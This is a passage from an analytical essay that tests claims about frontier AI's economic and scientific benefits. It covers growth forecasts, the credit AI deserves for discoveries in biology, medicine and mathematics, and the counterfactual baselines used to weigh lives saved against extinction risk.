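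Some defenders of nuclear power later claimed that Strauss had meant fusion, which joins atoms and was then secret, rather than fission, which splits them and powers today's reactors. In the NRC's *Too Cheap to Meter*, the historian Thomas Wellock found no evidence for this in Strauss's papers. A few days after his original remark, Strauss was asked on the radio about commercial power from "atomic piles", an old name for fission reactors, and said the day might be "close at hand". When he revealed the fusion programme in 1955, he called it a very long-range prospect.

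Electricity companies disliked the phrase from the start. The president of one in Cleveland called it "a myth" because fuel made up only a small part of a customer's bill. Even if uranium had been free, customers would still have paid for the power station, the wires and the staff. Strauss had picked out an input that was about to become cheap, but, like the free drawings for a house, it wasn't what made the final product expensive.

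Households continued to pay for electricity, and in 2003 the chairman of the Nuclear Energy Institute, an industry body, still complained that the quotation had "plagued" his industry. Strauss had told the science writers that he was making his predictions as a private person because "a serious governmental body" shouldn't make them. Wellock thinks he may have expected people to remember that distinction. Executives who make bolder forecasts in interviews than in formal filings might also hope that people will distinguish between the two.

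Altman told Axios in 2024 that the phrase was "not a literal statement, but it's a nice aspiration" (Axios' *Altman's hazy AI utopia* (2024)). In March 2026 he called it an old energy-industry phrase that "didn't quite work", while predicting that people would buy intelligence from OpenAI "on a meter", according to Gizmodo's *Sam Altman Says Intelligence Will Be a Utility*. Huxiu reports that OpenAI later planned to charge for whole tasks instead of tokens, but customers objected because they preferred a price they could understand.

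Strauss's mistake doesn't show that Altman is also wrong. Strauss spoke before the United States had any commercial nuclear power stations, whereas the price of AI has already fallen a long way. But the precedent does show that a cheap input is not enough to make people much richer. Whether cheap intelligence does so depends on how much of the economy's work it can do.

### What economists predict

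One of the lowest estimates comes from Daron Acemoglu, an economist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024) starts from an estimate that AI could take over or assist about 20% of work in the American economy. Acemoglu assumes that businesses will find it profitable to use AI for about 23% of that within ten years, or 4.6% of all work. He expects total costs on those tasks to fall by about 14%, and multiplying 4.6% by 14% gives a rise in productivity of roughly 0.7% over the decade. Total output would rise by about 1%, because businesses would also invest more.

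Acemoglu's answer depends heavily on the 4.6% figure. If AI took over half of all work and halved the cost of that work, the same multiplication would give a gain of 25% over ten years, or a little over 2% a year. He also leaves out major scientific discoveries made by AI, because he doubts they will have much effect within a decade. Both choices are reasonable for the models he was writing about, but anyone who expects powerful AI by 2030 will reject them.

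More recent forecasts are higher but still modest. In September 2025 the Penn Wharton Budget Model, a research group at the University of Pennsylvania, estimated that AI would raise American output by 1.5% by 2035 and 3.7% by 2075. In *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, Charles Jones, whose earlier model weighs growth against extinction, and Christopher Tonetti model machines taking over research as well as production. Growth accelerates, but so slowly that output is only about 4% higher in 2040, and 19% higher in 2060, than it would otherwise have been.

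At the other extreme, Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu examine in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation* (2023) whether AI could make the world economy grow about ten times faster than it does now, or about 30% a year. At that rate, output would rise nearly fourteenfold in a decade. Today, a country that becomes richer can buy more machines but can't quickly produce more workers. If AI could do nearly all human work, companies could spend their profits on more AI workers, which would generate more profit to reinvest. Erdil and Besiroglu consider nine objections and conclude that explosive growth is plausible, but that no one should be highly confident of it.

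### Why the forecasts differ so much

The share of work that AI takes over makes the largest difference. Suppose AI did some tasks instantly and at no cost, and everyone who used to do them moved to the remaining tasks. If AI did Acemoglu's 4.6% of all work, output would rise by about 5%. If it did half, output would double, and if it did 90%, output would rise tenfold. The last 10% would then be the bottleneck, and better AI would make no difference until it could do some of that work too. Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones argue in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (2017) that tasks that are essential but hard to improve hold back the whole economy.

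Moving the workers to other jobs would not be easy. A tax adviser can't retrain as a plumber in a week, and the law requires that people do some tasks, such as a judge's.

Economists also disagree about the returns to research. New ideas tend to become harder to find. Nicholas Bloom and colleagues showed in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020) that doubling the density of computer chips took more than 18 times as many researchers as it had in the early 1970s. AI could make up for this by adding researchers, but only if it adds them quickly enough.

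Suppose AI does all research, and each time technology doubles, the number of AI researchers doubles too. The first doubling takes ten years. How long the next ones take depends on how much more research each doubling needs than the one before:

| Research needed, compared with the previous doubling | First doubling | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times as much | 10 years | 7.5 years | 5.6 years | 4.2 years |
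| Twice as much | 10 years | 10 years | 10 years | 10 years |
| 3 times as much | 10 years | 15 years | 22.5 years | 33.8 years |

In the top row, progress keeps speeding up, and technology becomes infinitely advanced within 40 years according to the calculation. Limits it ignores, such as a shortage of energy or materials, would stop the acceleration before then. In the bottom row, progress slows down even though machines do all the research. Nobody knows which row describes AI research, let alone research in general, so economists who agree about everything AI will be able to do could still disagree about whether growth will explode.

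The low forecasts would barely support the net-benefit defence. Jones's extinction model assumes growth of 10% a year, and even that justifies only a small risk unless people also live longer. An extra 1% or 4% over a decade or more would justify far less. A defence of frontier AI based on abundance therefore needs growth close to the explosive forecast, and needs the gains to reach the people who bear the risk.

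### From faster work to more output

Altman wrote in 2025 that scientists were already telling OpenAI they were two or three times more productive. Even if they were right about their own work, that doesn't mean science was producing two or three times as many results.

Software is a good place to compare the promise with results, because AI is unusually good at writing it. According to Tangermann's *Sam Altman Says AI Will Cause Massive Deflation*, Altman predicted in January 2026 that by the end of the year, $1,000 worth of AI use could let one person finish software that had previously taken a whole team much longer. But in September 2026, MIT Sloan reported that the economists Demirer, Musolff and Yang had found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, without a matching rise in downloads.

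If the 180% figure is accurate, developers did 2.8 times as much coding for 1.3 times as many releases, so each release took more than twice as much coding as before. Work that AI hadn't made much faster, such as testing a program or deciding what users want, may have held them up. AI may also write more code than a job needs. More encouragingly, people may have been writing small programs for themselves and never releasing them. Someone who automates her own accounts benefits in a way that counts of releases and downloads don't measure.

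In McKinsey's August 2026 survey, 37% of firms reported any effect of AI on their earnings before interest and tax, the same share as a year earlier. Among firms with revenue above $1 billion, the share expanding their use of AI agents rose from 27% to 40%. These figures cover different groups of firms and depend on what managers chose to report. The 37% also counts a firm that saved a few thousand dollars the same as one that doubled its profits, so the average effect could have grown while the share stayed flat.

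Earnings can also fail to reflect benefits to customers. If every accountancy firm used AI to halve its costs and competition forced them all to halve their fees, their profits might not change, but their clients would be better off. Flat earnings are therefore weak evidence against abundance, though they are stronger evidence against the idea that businesses have found an easy way to profit from cheap AI.

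Some of the delay comes from habit. Sam Altman admitted in August 2026 that after GPT-4 appeared he had expected software companies to change much faster than they did, and that he had underestimated the inertia of people and the economy. He still copies and pastes and keeps his own to-do lists, although his company sells an agent that could help. Factory owners were also slow to adapt to electricity. Many at first replaced the steam engine with one large electric motor, and gained much more once they rebuilt their factories around small ones.

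Early data can't rule out much larger gains later. Better models might test and design software as well as write it, which would remove the bottlenecks that developers face now. Researchers could check each year whether releases and downloads were catching up with coding activity. If they were catching up quickly, that would be a reason to raise the modest forecasts, at least for software.

But even excellent data about today's models couldn't settle whether growth will explode. The programmers and firms in these studies used AI alongside human staff, whereas Erdil and Besiroglu's argument is about AI that can replace people in nearly all work. Economists would need to observe an economy that already had such AI, and by then everyone would be exposed to the risks that the growth was supposed to justify.

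## Which gains can be attributed to frontier AI

Besides making forecasts, developers point to things AI has already done, such as predicting the shapes of proteins and proving new theorems. These successes support the promises only to the extent that frontier models caused them.

Suppose a drone with a camera spots a lost climber at noon, and a search party on foot would have reached her at one o'clock. The drone did the hard part, which was finding her. But it spared her an hour in the cold, and it saved her life only if she would have died within that hour. The rescue is a good reason to buy more camera drones, but it doesn't justify building drones that carry missiles.

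How much credit AI deserves for a scientific result depends partly on whether it took the decisive step, whether people would have got the result as soon without it, and whether it was a frontier general-purpose model or a narrow system. In medicine it also matters whether any patient has benefited, since a molecule that has only worked in a test tube has not yet helped anyone.

Shares of the credit for a discovery need not add up to 100%. If a discovery needed both an AI model and a biologist, the absence of either would have prevented it. The model's developer can therefore truthfully say that the discovery would not have happened without the model, and still leave readers with an inflated idea of what the model did.

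### AlphaFold as evidence

People who argue that AI helps science most often cite AlphaFold. Before AlphaFold, biologists worked out a protein's shape by firing X-rays at crystals of the protein or by using electron microscopes, and either method could take months or years. In 2020 the organisers of a competition tested AlphaFold on proteins whose shapes laboratories had measured but not yet published. Its median score was 92.4 out of 100, and a prediction that scores about 90 is roughly as accurate as an experiment.

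Biologists can now look up a protein's predicted shape in seconds. *AlphaFold accelerates artificial intelligence powered drug discovery* (Ren, Ding, Zheng and colleagues, 2023) describes how researchers started from the predicted shape of a protein linked to liver cancer and, within 30 days and after making only seven compounds, found one that bound to it. The Innovation Growth Lab, a research group, found that scientists who used AlphaFold submitted over 40% more new experimental structures, though part of the difference may be because the most productive laboratories adopted it soonest.

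A predicted protein shape is still a hypothesis. *AlphaFold predictions are valuable hypotheses* (Terwilliger et al., 2024) compared predictions with experimental data and found that many matched closely, but some were wrong even where AlphaFold rated its confidence as very high. Doctors also can't tell from an accurate shape whether blocking the protein will help a patient.

AlphaFold took the decisive step in predicting the shapes of proteins, although it learned from about 170,000 structures that scientists had measured over half a century. Other researchers would probably have reached similar accuracy eventually. In 2021, David Baker's group at the University of Washington published a program that was nearly as accurate, building on what DeepMind had revealed of its method. AlphaFold may therefore have brought good predictions forward by several years, which is a large gain for biology.

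But it is a narrow system. DeepMind trained it in about 11 days on 128 processor cores, a tiny fraction of the computing a frontier model needs. As Scripps News' *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* explains, its strength comes from training on a narrow, specialised dataset. Its success is weak evidence for the benefits of general-purpose models, because it didn't depend on building one.

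A defender of the developers can reply that AlphaFold shows AI can solve hard scientific problems. Scientists had struggled with protein folding for 50 years, and AlphaFold largely solved it by learning from data. If AI can do that once, it may do it again in other fields, and a general-purpose model could work on all of them.

AI's success at protein folding shows that it can make important contributions to science. But the problem suited AI unusually well, because there were thousands of solved examples to learn from and researchers could score each answer against an experiment. Alzheimer's has no comparable set of cured cases. Even if AI could repeat this success in every branch of biology, people might use a separate narrow system for each.

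Jonah Cool, who runs Anthropic's life sciences partnerships, told Fortune (2026) that AlphaFold was "incredible" but that Anthropic was offering something different, AI that works with scientists throughout their daily research. That may prove more valuable than AlphaFold, but Anthropic would have to show it with results from its own models.

A better reply is that narrow and general systems share ideas and engineers. AlphaFold used attention, a technique that researchers had developed for translating languages and that also underlies Claude and ChatGPT. Work on frontier models may therefore produce methods that improve future narrow tools, and frontier research would then deserve some of the credit for those tools. But this doesn't show that a company must train ever more capable general models to discover such methods.

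### AI-discovered drugs in clinical trials

Companies call a drug "AI-discovered" when AI chose the protein to attack, when it designed the molecule, or when it matched an old drug to a new disease. Jayatunga, Ayers, Bruens and colleagues (2024) counted the results of such drugs up to the end of 2023 in *How successful are AI-discovered drugs in clinical trials?*

| Phase | What it mainly tests | AI-discovered drugs that succeeded | Usual success rate |
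|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Safety and dose | 21 of 24 (88%) | 40–65% |
| 2 | Whether the drug seems to work | 4 of 10 (40%) | About the same |

Too few AI-discovered drugs had reached phase 3, the large trials that usually decide approval, to calculate a success rate. If the phase 1 and phase 2 rates held, about 35% of AI-discovered drugs would pass both phases, compared with about 20% of ordinary drugs. All of this substantial improvement would come from phase 1. AI seems to have helped chemists design molecules that people can tolerate, which is easier than working out what causes a disease.

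Even this conclusion is tentative. With only ten drugs in phase 2, the true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from 12% to 74%. The companies may also have picked easier targets than the rest of the industry.

Supporters most often cite rentosertib, a drug Insilico Medicine developed for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that scars the lungs and usually kills. Insilico's software proposed both the protein to target and the molecule. *A generative AI-discovered TNIK inhibitor for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis* (Xu, Ren, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports the phase 2a trial. Doctors in China randomly assigned 71 patients to a placebo or one of three doses for 12 weeks. The amount of air patients could blow out after a deep breath rose by an average of 98 millilitres on the highest dose and fell by an average of 20 on the placebo.

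Patients with this disease normally lose about 200 millilitres a year, so a lasting gain would be remarkable. But the trial was mainly designed to test safety, and only 18 patients received the highest dose and 17 the placebo. The plausible range for the change in the placebo group ran from a loss of 116 millilitres to a gain of 76, which overlaps with the range for the highest dose. Some patients also stopped treatment because of liver problems or diarrhoea. A few of the 71 patients may well have benefited, but only a larger and longer trial can establish that the drug works.

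Other AI-discovered drugs have failed. Exscientia's DSP-1181, which newspapers called the first AI-designed drug to enter human trials, went no further than phase 1. BenevolentAI's eczema cream was safe in a 2023 trial but relieved itching and inflammation no better than a placebo. In 2025, Recursion dropped a treatment for malformed blood vessels in the brain after longer follow-up did not confirm the early signs of improvement. Most drug candidates fail, so these three failures are weak evidence about AI, except that they show it hasn't removed the usual risk.

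Whether regulators have approved an AI-discovered drug depends on what counts as AI-discovered. NDTV reports that as of 2026 no AI-designed drug had reached "full clinical adoption", a vaguer standard than approval. The closest candidate is probably zasocitinib, a psoriasis pill that succeeded in large phase 3 trials in 2025. Its designers relied heavily on software that simulates the physics of molecules, so some people wouldn't call it an AI drug.

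AI has already helped patients, if matching an old drug to a new disease counts. In February 2020 BenevolentAI used machine learning to search the scientific literature and proposed the arthritis drug baricitinib for Covid-19. In a British trial of about 8,000 people in hospital, 12% of those given it died within 28 days, compared with 14% of the others. American regulators approved this use in 2022. Doctors were already testing similar drugs against Covid, so someone might have tried baricitinib anyway, but an early suggestion during a pandemic can save many lives.

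All these drugs came from software for drug discovery rather than from a frontier general-purpose model. This doesn't show that frontier models can't find drugs, because Anthropic released Claude only in 2023, and a drug search begun that year would normally still be years from approval. Kalinic reports that Anthropic announced in October 2026 that it had begun its own drug discovery. The first results in patients are probably some way off.

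### The melanoma vaccine

In August 2026 Moderna and Merck announced that a personalised vaccine had succeeded in a large trial against melanoma, the deadliest form of skin cancer. Doctors give the vaccine after surgery to stop the cancer coming back, not to prevent it in healthy people. The trial randomly assigned 1,137 patients to Merck's existing drug Keytruda, either alone or with the vaccine (ARY News, *Moderna shares surge after melanoma vaccine succeeds in large trial*, 2026). The full results showed that adding the vaccine cut the risk of recurrence or death by 42% (Steinzor, *Merck, Moderna Cancer Vaccine Cuts Melanoma Recurrence Risk by 42%*, 2026).

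The day after the announcement, the headline of Bolt's *AI Just Helped Create a Personalized Cancer Vaccine* (2026) gave AI part of the credit. Four days later, the headline of Atlantico's *Moderna a découvert un vaccin contre le cancer de la peau* (2026) added that the discovery was not thanks to AI, because the vaccine is based on proven technology.

AI helps choose the targets for Moderna's cancer vaccine but does not design the treatment on its own, according to IBTimes UK's *Moderna's Vaccine Breakthrough Supported by AI*. A tumour's mutations produce abnormal proteins called neoantigens, which the immune system can learn to attack. There may be too many to fit in one vaccine, so an algorithm predicts which will provoke the strongest response and selects up to 34. Moderna then makes a vaccine with instructions for those targets.

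Murad Alam, a dermatologist at Northwestern Medicine in Chicago, makes the best case for crediting AI. In AMAC's *New Cancer Vaccine Shows Promise Against Deadly Melanoma*, he says that designing a vaccine for each patient wouldn't be feasible without AI. If he is right, AI was necessary, but so were the surgeons, the gene-sequencing machines, the drug Keytruda and decades of mRNA research.

The trial can't separate the algorithm's contribution from that of the rest of the treatment, because vaccinated patients received both together. Researchers could measure it by giving a third group a vaccine with targets chosen by a simple rule, such as the 34 most common mutations. If that vaccine cut the risk by 35%, they could attribute the difference between 35% and 42% to the algorithm, and they could attribute much more to it if the simpler vaccine had no effect.

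The algorithm is narrow. The companies' scientists describe it as a "deterministic machine learning bioinformatic algorithm", according to ASCO AI in Oncology's *Machine Learning–Designed Individualized Neoantigen Therapy* (2026). "Deterministic" means that it always gives the same answer for the same tumour. The companies didn't mention AI in their August press release, and they began an earlier trial of the vaccine in 2019, three years before ChatGPT appeared. So AI has contributed to a treatment that helps cancer patients, but the benefit did not come from frontier models. Researchers don't yet know whether the vaccine helps people live longer.

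### The enzymes that Anthropic and a Copenhagen group both found

A discovery at Anthropic's own laboratory is more relevant evidence because it did involve a frontier model. On 23 September 2026, Anthropic announced in *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* that Claude had made the discovery "with only high-level direction from our scientists". The enzyme system is the possible gene-editing tool that Anthropic later described to investors.

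Anthropic's scientists asked Claude to search a large DNA database for interesting reverse transcriptases, enzymes that copy RNA (a molecule related to DNA) into DNA. About 950 agents worked for 21 hours. According to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic unveils discovery of new enzyme system spotted by Claude model*, they found more than 200,000 genes for such enzymes and chose 20 for a closer look. One agent noticed a long series of repeated DNA sequences beside one of the genes, in a virus that infects bacteria. The repeats resemble those in the bacterial system behind CRISPR gene editing. The scientists' laboratory experiments then showed that the repeats produce several short pieces of RNA.

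Within days Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a biologist at the University of Copenhagen, said his group had been studying the same enzymes for four years. He had found them in 2022, before Claude was on sale, and he is named on a 2023 patent application covering them. According to The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic's artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026), he and his colleagues had also noticed the repeats more than a year before Anthropic's announcement. They had not published any of this, but Mestre had shared drafts of his dissertation and of a paper with Claude while using it for work.

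Mestre feared that Anthropic had trained later models on what he had told Claude. Anthropic replied that it had not trained Claude on any users' conversations, that its biologists had no access to them, and that it knew of no earlier publication describing the system. Mestre admits he can't show that Anthropic took his work. He told CNN, in an interview that Scripps News carried, that he thought it more plausible that Anthropic's scientists gave Claude more knowledge and direction than the announcement suggested.

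Some of that direction is public. The scientists chose the type of enzyme and gave the agents five examples. Ilya Finkelstein, a molecular biologist at the University of Texas at Austin, pointed out that four of the paper's six authors are senior molecular biologists, and that the lead author used to work for Jennifer Doudna, who shared a Nobel Prize for CRISPR. Diario TI's *Anthropic usa agentes de Claude para hallar un patrón biológico inédito* notes that a 2021 study had already described one of these enzymes and the stretch of DNA beside it, though not the pattern of repeats.

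If Anthropic's account is accurate, Claude took the decisive step in its own search by spotting the repeats and recognising that they mattered. Gustavo Sudre, a professor at King's College London, called it a "real shift" that Claude had to judge for itself what was interesting. But Mestre's group already had the result and had drafted a paper, so Claude can at most have made it public somewhat sooner.

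No patient has benefited, because nobody knows what the system does in nature or whether it can edit genes. Shares in gene-editing companies fell shortly after the announcement, so investors seem to have reacted before those questions were answered.

Mestre's own work may be better evidence for the usefulness of frontier AI. Claude can't have caused his first discovery, but he later used it to write code and draft papers, and said that he had "completely switched" his way of doing science. Thousands of other researchers may be saving time in the same way. These savings are hard to measure because researchers don't usually report the small tasks that a model helped them finish faster. The dispute has reduced the savings in at least one laboratory, since Mestre is now ending his projects with Claude.

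### General-purpose models that use narrow tools

Credit is harder to divide when a frontier model uses narrow tools. In a test described in pharmaphorum's *Claude Science outperforms experts in protein binder task*, two Claude models designed proteins to stick to 15 targets. Such proteins can be starting points for medicines. Outside companies made and tested the proteins. The models succeeded with 14 of the 15 targets, and about a quarter of their designs worked. For many targets, they did better than the entrants in earlier design competitions.

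This result is more solid than a computer prediction because laboratories checked it. But Adaptyv Bio, which took part in the test, says that in this kind of work general models plan and coordinate while specialised models predict and design the proteins. Measuring Claude's contribution would require comparing it with a skilled biologist who had the same tools, time and number of attempts. Suppose (the numbers are invented) that 20% of the biologist's designs worked and 25% of Claude's did. Claude would deserve credit for the extra five percentage points and for saving the biologist's time, which might be worth more. The specialised models would deserve much of the credit for the other 20 points.

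### From the withdrawn Erdős claims to 722 manuscripts

Frontier models have their strongest claim to credit in mathematics, where they need no laboratory and other people can check a proof. But OpenAI's first big claim there was wrong. In October 2025, the company's executive Kevin Weil posted that GPT-5 had solved ten unsolved problems posed by the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős. Thomas Bloom runs a website that lists these problems, and he marked one as open if he personally knew of no solution. GPT-5 had found papers in which mathematicians had already solved the ten problems. Bloom called Weil's claim "a dramatic misrepresentation", and Weil deleted his post.

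GPT-5 had still done something useful by finding forgotten proofs, which allowed Bloom to correct his list. But human mathematicians had solved the problems, in some cases decades earlier. The model deserved credit for an excellent literature search, not for the solutions Weil had attributed to it.

Better evidence came within three months. In January 2026 GPT-5.2 produced a proof for Erdős problem 728, and another AI system translated it into Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. The mathematician Terence Tao judged that AI had solved the problem largely on its own, after some human feedback on a first attempt. But he noted that mathematicians had already proved similar results by similar methods.

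In September 2026 OpenAI made a far larger claim, that an unreleased model had solved the Navier–Stokes problem. The problem is whether the equations that describe moving fluids always have well-behaved solutions, and it carries a $1 million prize. OpenAI first announced its result on a call with reporters. Stan (2026), in *OpenAI says it solved Navier-Stokes. Nobody has seen the proof*, contrasted this with the mathematicians who disputed the credit and had published proofs that a computer could check. One leading mathematician said he had for some time been using OpenAI's models to work towards a solution. As with Mestre's enzymes, outsiders would need to know what the model had learned from him to divide the credit.

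According to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI's AI solving problems that stumped researchers*, OpenAI said the model found the solution in 88 hours, and that translating it into Lean and checking it took another 17. Mint still called it a "proposed solution" after OpenAI's next release in October. The prize rules require publication, then at least two years' wait to see whether mathematicians accept the proof.

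On 6 October OpenAI published 722 manuscripts containing 372 groups of results. It had given the model about 4,000 problems, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI releases 372 groups of math results from unreleased frontier AI model*, or about 11 for each group of results. Without the number of attempts, a reader might think that the model solves almost everything. The average result took about as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro. The results include improvements to important computer algorithms and a claimed solution to the four-dimensional Kakeya conjecture, a well-known geometry problem.

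OpenAI released Lean versions of many of the proofs, and these are the most trustworthy because a computer has checked their logic. *OpenAI Releases 722 AI Math Manuscripts, Warns of Errors* (Chen, 2026) reports OpenAI's warning that results without a Lean version might contain errors. The day after the release, OpenAI withdrew three papers because of a wrong sign and revised 14 others. Those 17 papers are about 2% of the total, but the true error rate could be higher, because mathematicians had barely begun to read the papers.

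Even a proof written in Lean needs human review. The computer confirms that the proof establishes the statement someone typed in, but not that this is the statement mathematicians care about. For example, if a programmer tries to prove that every bridge in a city is safe but accidentally enters an empty list of bridges, the computer will accept the proof because the list contains no unsafe bridge. Mathematicians therefore have to check the definitions and assumptions. They also have to decide whether the result is new.

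Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* says OpenAI's advisory group of mathematicians confirmed the results. But Business Standard's *OpenAI shares summaries of math problems solved by its unreleased model* says the group advises on how to publish such results, which doesn't require checking 722 papers.

How much the model did alone also remains unverified. OpenAI told Scientific American that nearly every paper came from one agent answering one prompt, but it did not publish the prompts. If a prompt suggested a promising method rather than just stating the problem, its writer had already done part of the decisive step. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), said people should treat the claim as unverified until OpenAI releases the model and others can repeat the results.

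These doubts concern the details. Even if a tenth of the papers were wrong and another tenth repeated older work, a general-purpose model would still have produced hundreds of new results in a short time. No narrow system has done anything comparable across so many areas of mathematics. This is good evidence that frontier AI can make discoveries, and it makes Amodei's forecast about biology somewhat more believable.

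But the benefit to the public is still small. Engineers already simulate the flow of air and water on computers, and a proof about the equations won't by itself give them a better aeroplane. The improved algorithms could be useful sooner. Success in mathematics may not carry over to medicine, because a biologist can't confirm a cure by having a computer check each step, as a mathematician can with a proof. Frontier AI's clearest achievements are in mathematics, where few lives depend on them, and the clearest benefits to patients have come from narrow systems.

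### How a false measurement can spread

In late 2024, Aidan Toner-Rodgers, a doctoral student in economics at MIT, posted a paper that seemed to measure AI's contribution to science properly. *Artificial Intelligence, Scientific Discovery, and Product Innovation* described a large American company that had given an AI tool to 1,018 scientists looking for new materials. The company had supposedly introduced the tool to randomly chosen teams at different times, so the teams still waiting for it showed what would have happened without AI. According to the paper, scientists with the tool discovered 44% more materials and filed 39% more patents.

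Many people had wanted figures like these. Newspapers reported them, and the MIT economists Daron Acemoglu and David Autor praised the work. Acemoglu's praise can't have come from enthusiasm for AI, because his own growth forecast is so low. The paper also appealed to pessimists, because 82% of the scientists supposedly enjoyed their jobs less.

In January 2025 a computer scientist raised doubts about the paper with Acemoglu and Autor, who reported them to MIT. The university investigated and announced in May that it had "no confidence" in the data or in the truth of the research. It asked for the paper to be withdrawn and said the author was no longer at MIT. It gave no details of what was wrong, citing privacy rules.

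Readers were unlikely to discover the problem themselves. The paper did not name the company, so nobody could ask it whether the experiment had happened. Toner-Rodgers had submitted the paper to a journal, but none had published it. A journalist might reasonably have trusted the two economists, who had trusted the student's data. Each new article made the figure look better established, though all of them relied on the same unpublished data.

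Someone who put "44% more materials" on a slide in December 2024 would have corrected it only if they heard MIT's announcement five months later and remembered the slide. Even if the figures had been genuine, they would have shown the value of a narrow tool for designing materials, not of a model like Claude or ChatGPT.

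## What the benefits are measured against

Although it was discredited, the study of materials scientists described a sensible comparison between teams that had the AI tool and teams still waiting for it. Nobody can run that experiment on the whole world, so anyone measuring the benefits of frontier AI has to imagine a counterfactual baseline, which is what would have happened without it.

### One cure under four baselines

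Suppose a disease kills a million people a year, and a developer builds an AI that finds a cure, which reaches everyone in January 2036. Building the AI carries a 10% chance of extinction. The table shows how many lives the developer can claim to have saved, depending on what would have happened if it had not built the AI. (All the numbers are invented.)

| What would have happened instead | Cure arrives | Lives the developer saved | Chance that AI causes extinction |
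|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody builds advanced AI | January 2076 | 40 million | 0% |
| Companies build only narrow AI | January 2051 | 15 million | 1% |
| Developers build the same AI later and more safely | January 2038 | 2 million | 7% |
| A rival builds the same AI | July 2036 | 500,000 | 10% |

"AI cured the disease in 2036" would be true whichever alternative the cure is compared with. But the benefit of the cure is 80 times as large if the alternative is a world without advanced AI as it is if the alternative is a world with a rival developer.

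The added risk also depends on the comparison. The developer has added ten percentage points of risk compared with a world without advanced AI, but none compared with a world in which a rival builds the same system. It may use either comparison as long as it uses the same one for the lives saved and the risk, so it can't claim both 40 million lives saved and no added risk.

The 0% covers only extinction caused by AI. Bostrom points out that a world without superintelligence would still face other threats to its survival, and he expects these to grow as other powerful technologies appear.

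### Which baselines the developers use

In a sentence from *Machines of Loving Grace* that Lockwood quotes in his notes on the essay, Amodei measures his compressed century of medical progress against what "human biologists would have achieved" without powerful AI. This comparison is a natural way to describe what a technology can do, but it makes the benefit look as large as possible and doesn't show what patients would lose if Anthropic waited two years.

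Amodei measures the danger against a different baseline. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), he argues that by building carefully Anthropic could "reduce the overall risk from AI" below what it would be if the company didn't exist. Other companies would still be building AI in that world. He made the two comparisons two years apart and doesn't combine them. But a reader who remembers both will credit Anthropic with a century of medical progress and with making the world safer, and no single baseline supports both claims.

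Both baselines appear in one sentence of Amodei's September 2026 essay calling for a slowdown, *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He writes that not building AI "deprives humanity of benefits" or leaves it to authoritarian powers. But if China built it anyway, humanity might still get many of the cures.

In *Machines of Loving Grace*, Amodei says that AI and many of its benefits seem "inevitable" unless the risks derail everything, because market forces are driving the technology. He gives this as a reason to concentrate on the risks, which people can change. That is a good reason, but if the benefits would come anyway, Anthropic can claim little credit for them beyond bringing them sooner or more safely.

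Hassabis and Musk usually give no baseline. Someone who hears that AI will end disease will probably compare that future with today's medicine. Medicine would also improve without AI, so this comparison makes AI's benefits look larger than even Amodei's comparison does.

### Whether narrow AI could bring the cures

Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who leads the American non-profit Future of Life Institute, argues for the narrow alternative in his 2025 essay *Keep the Future Human*. He thinks the greatest danger comes from combining high intelligence, generality and autonomy in one system. He says society should refuse to build such systems and could get most of what it wants from AI tools that people control.

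Narrow AI looks most promising for diseases whose causes scientists already understand. Doctors often know which gene is faulty in a genetic disease, so a specialised program could help design a treatment that corrects it. A vaccine designer may know which viral protein to attack. In cancer, an algorithm already chooses the targets for Moderna's personalised vaccine. AlphaFold's record also shows how much a narrow system can achieve with plenty of good data.

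Amodei replies that data is usually what biologists lack. He recalls that when he measured the proteins in cells, even huge datasets left out basic facts, such as which type of cell a protein had come from. Sceptics say that AI can analyse data better but can't improve its quality ("garbage in, garbage out"). He thinks this is true of a data-analysis tool but not of his virtual biologist, which would speed up the whole research process.

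If scientists needed six years to find the cause of a disease and two more to design a drug, a program that designed drugs instantly would save two of the eight years. A virtual biologist that did everything ten times faster would save more than seven. If the cause were already known, the program would save both years of design work, and the virtual biologist would be no faster than the program. So Aguirre's alternative is weakest for Alzheimer's, most mental illness and ageing, whose causes scientists understand poorly.

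One option in between is for human biologists to run the experiments using a dozen narrow tools. Another is for a company to train a virtual biologist that knows little about computer security and has no internet access. The virtual biologist would be less able to attack a power grid, but it would need to understand viruses, order materials and direct laboratory staff, abilities a terrorist would also want.

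Narrow AI would also reduce the harm of waiting for superintelligence. Bostrom imagines people becoming confident that, even without superintelligence, the rate of age-related decline will fall by 90% within five years. It might then make sense to wait 50 years to launch superintelligence, after safety researchers had made it much less dangerous, because most people alive today could expect to live to see it. But he doubts that AI just short of superintelligence would reduce deaths quickly, since new treatments need long trials and then time to spread around the world.

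### What a year's delay costs

About 60 million of the world's roughly 8.3 billion people die each year, or 0.7%. If powerful AI would end all deaths on the day it arrived, a one-year delay would mean about 60 million more deaths. Extinction would kill all 8.3 billion people, so each percentage point of extinction risk adds 83 million expected deaths. A one-year delay is therefore worthwhile if it lowers the chance of extinction by more than about 0.7 percentage points.

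That figure depends on several generous assumptions about the cures. The table shows how much a year's delay would have to reduce the risk if they were relaxed:

| Assumption | Reduction needed, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| AI certainly succeeds and ends all deaths at once | 0.72 |
| AI prevents only half of deaths | 0.36 |
| AI has a 25% chance of causing extinction, so it may not save those who die waiting | 0.54 |
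| A year's delay to AI delays the cures by only six months | 0.36 |
| All three changes together | 0.14 |

If cures arrived gradually over ten years, a year's delay in developing powerful AI would push back every one of them, so the total loss would still be about a year's worth of preventable deaths, spread over the decade. Delay would do less harm only if some of the slow work could go ahead without powerful AI. For example, hospitals could spend the year recruiting trial staff, and regulators could decide which early signs of success they would accept.

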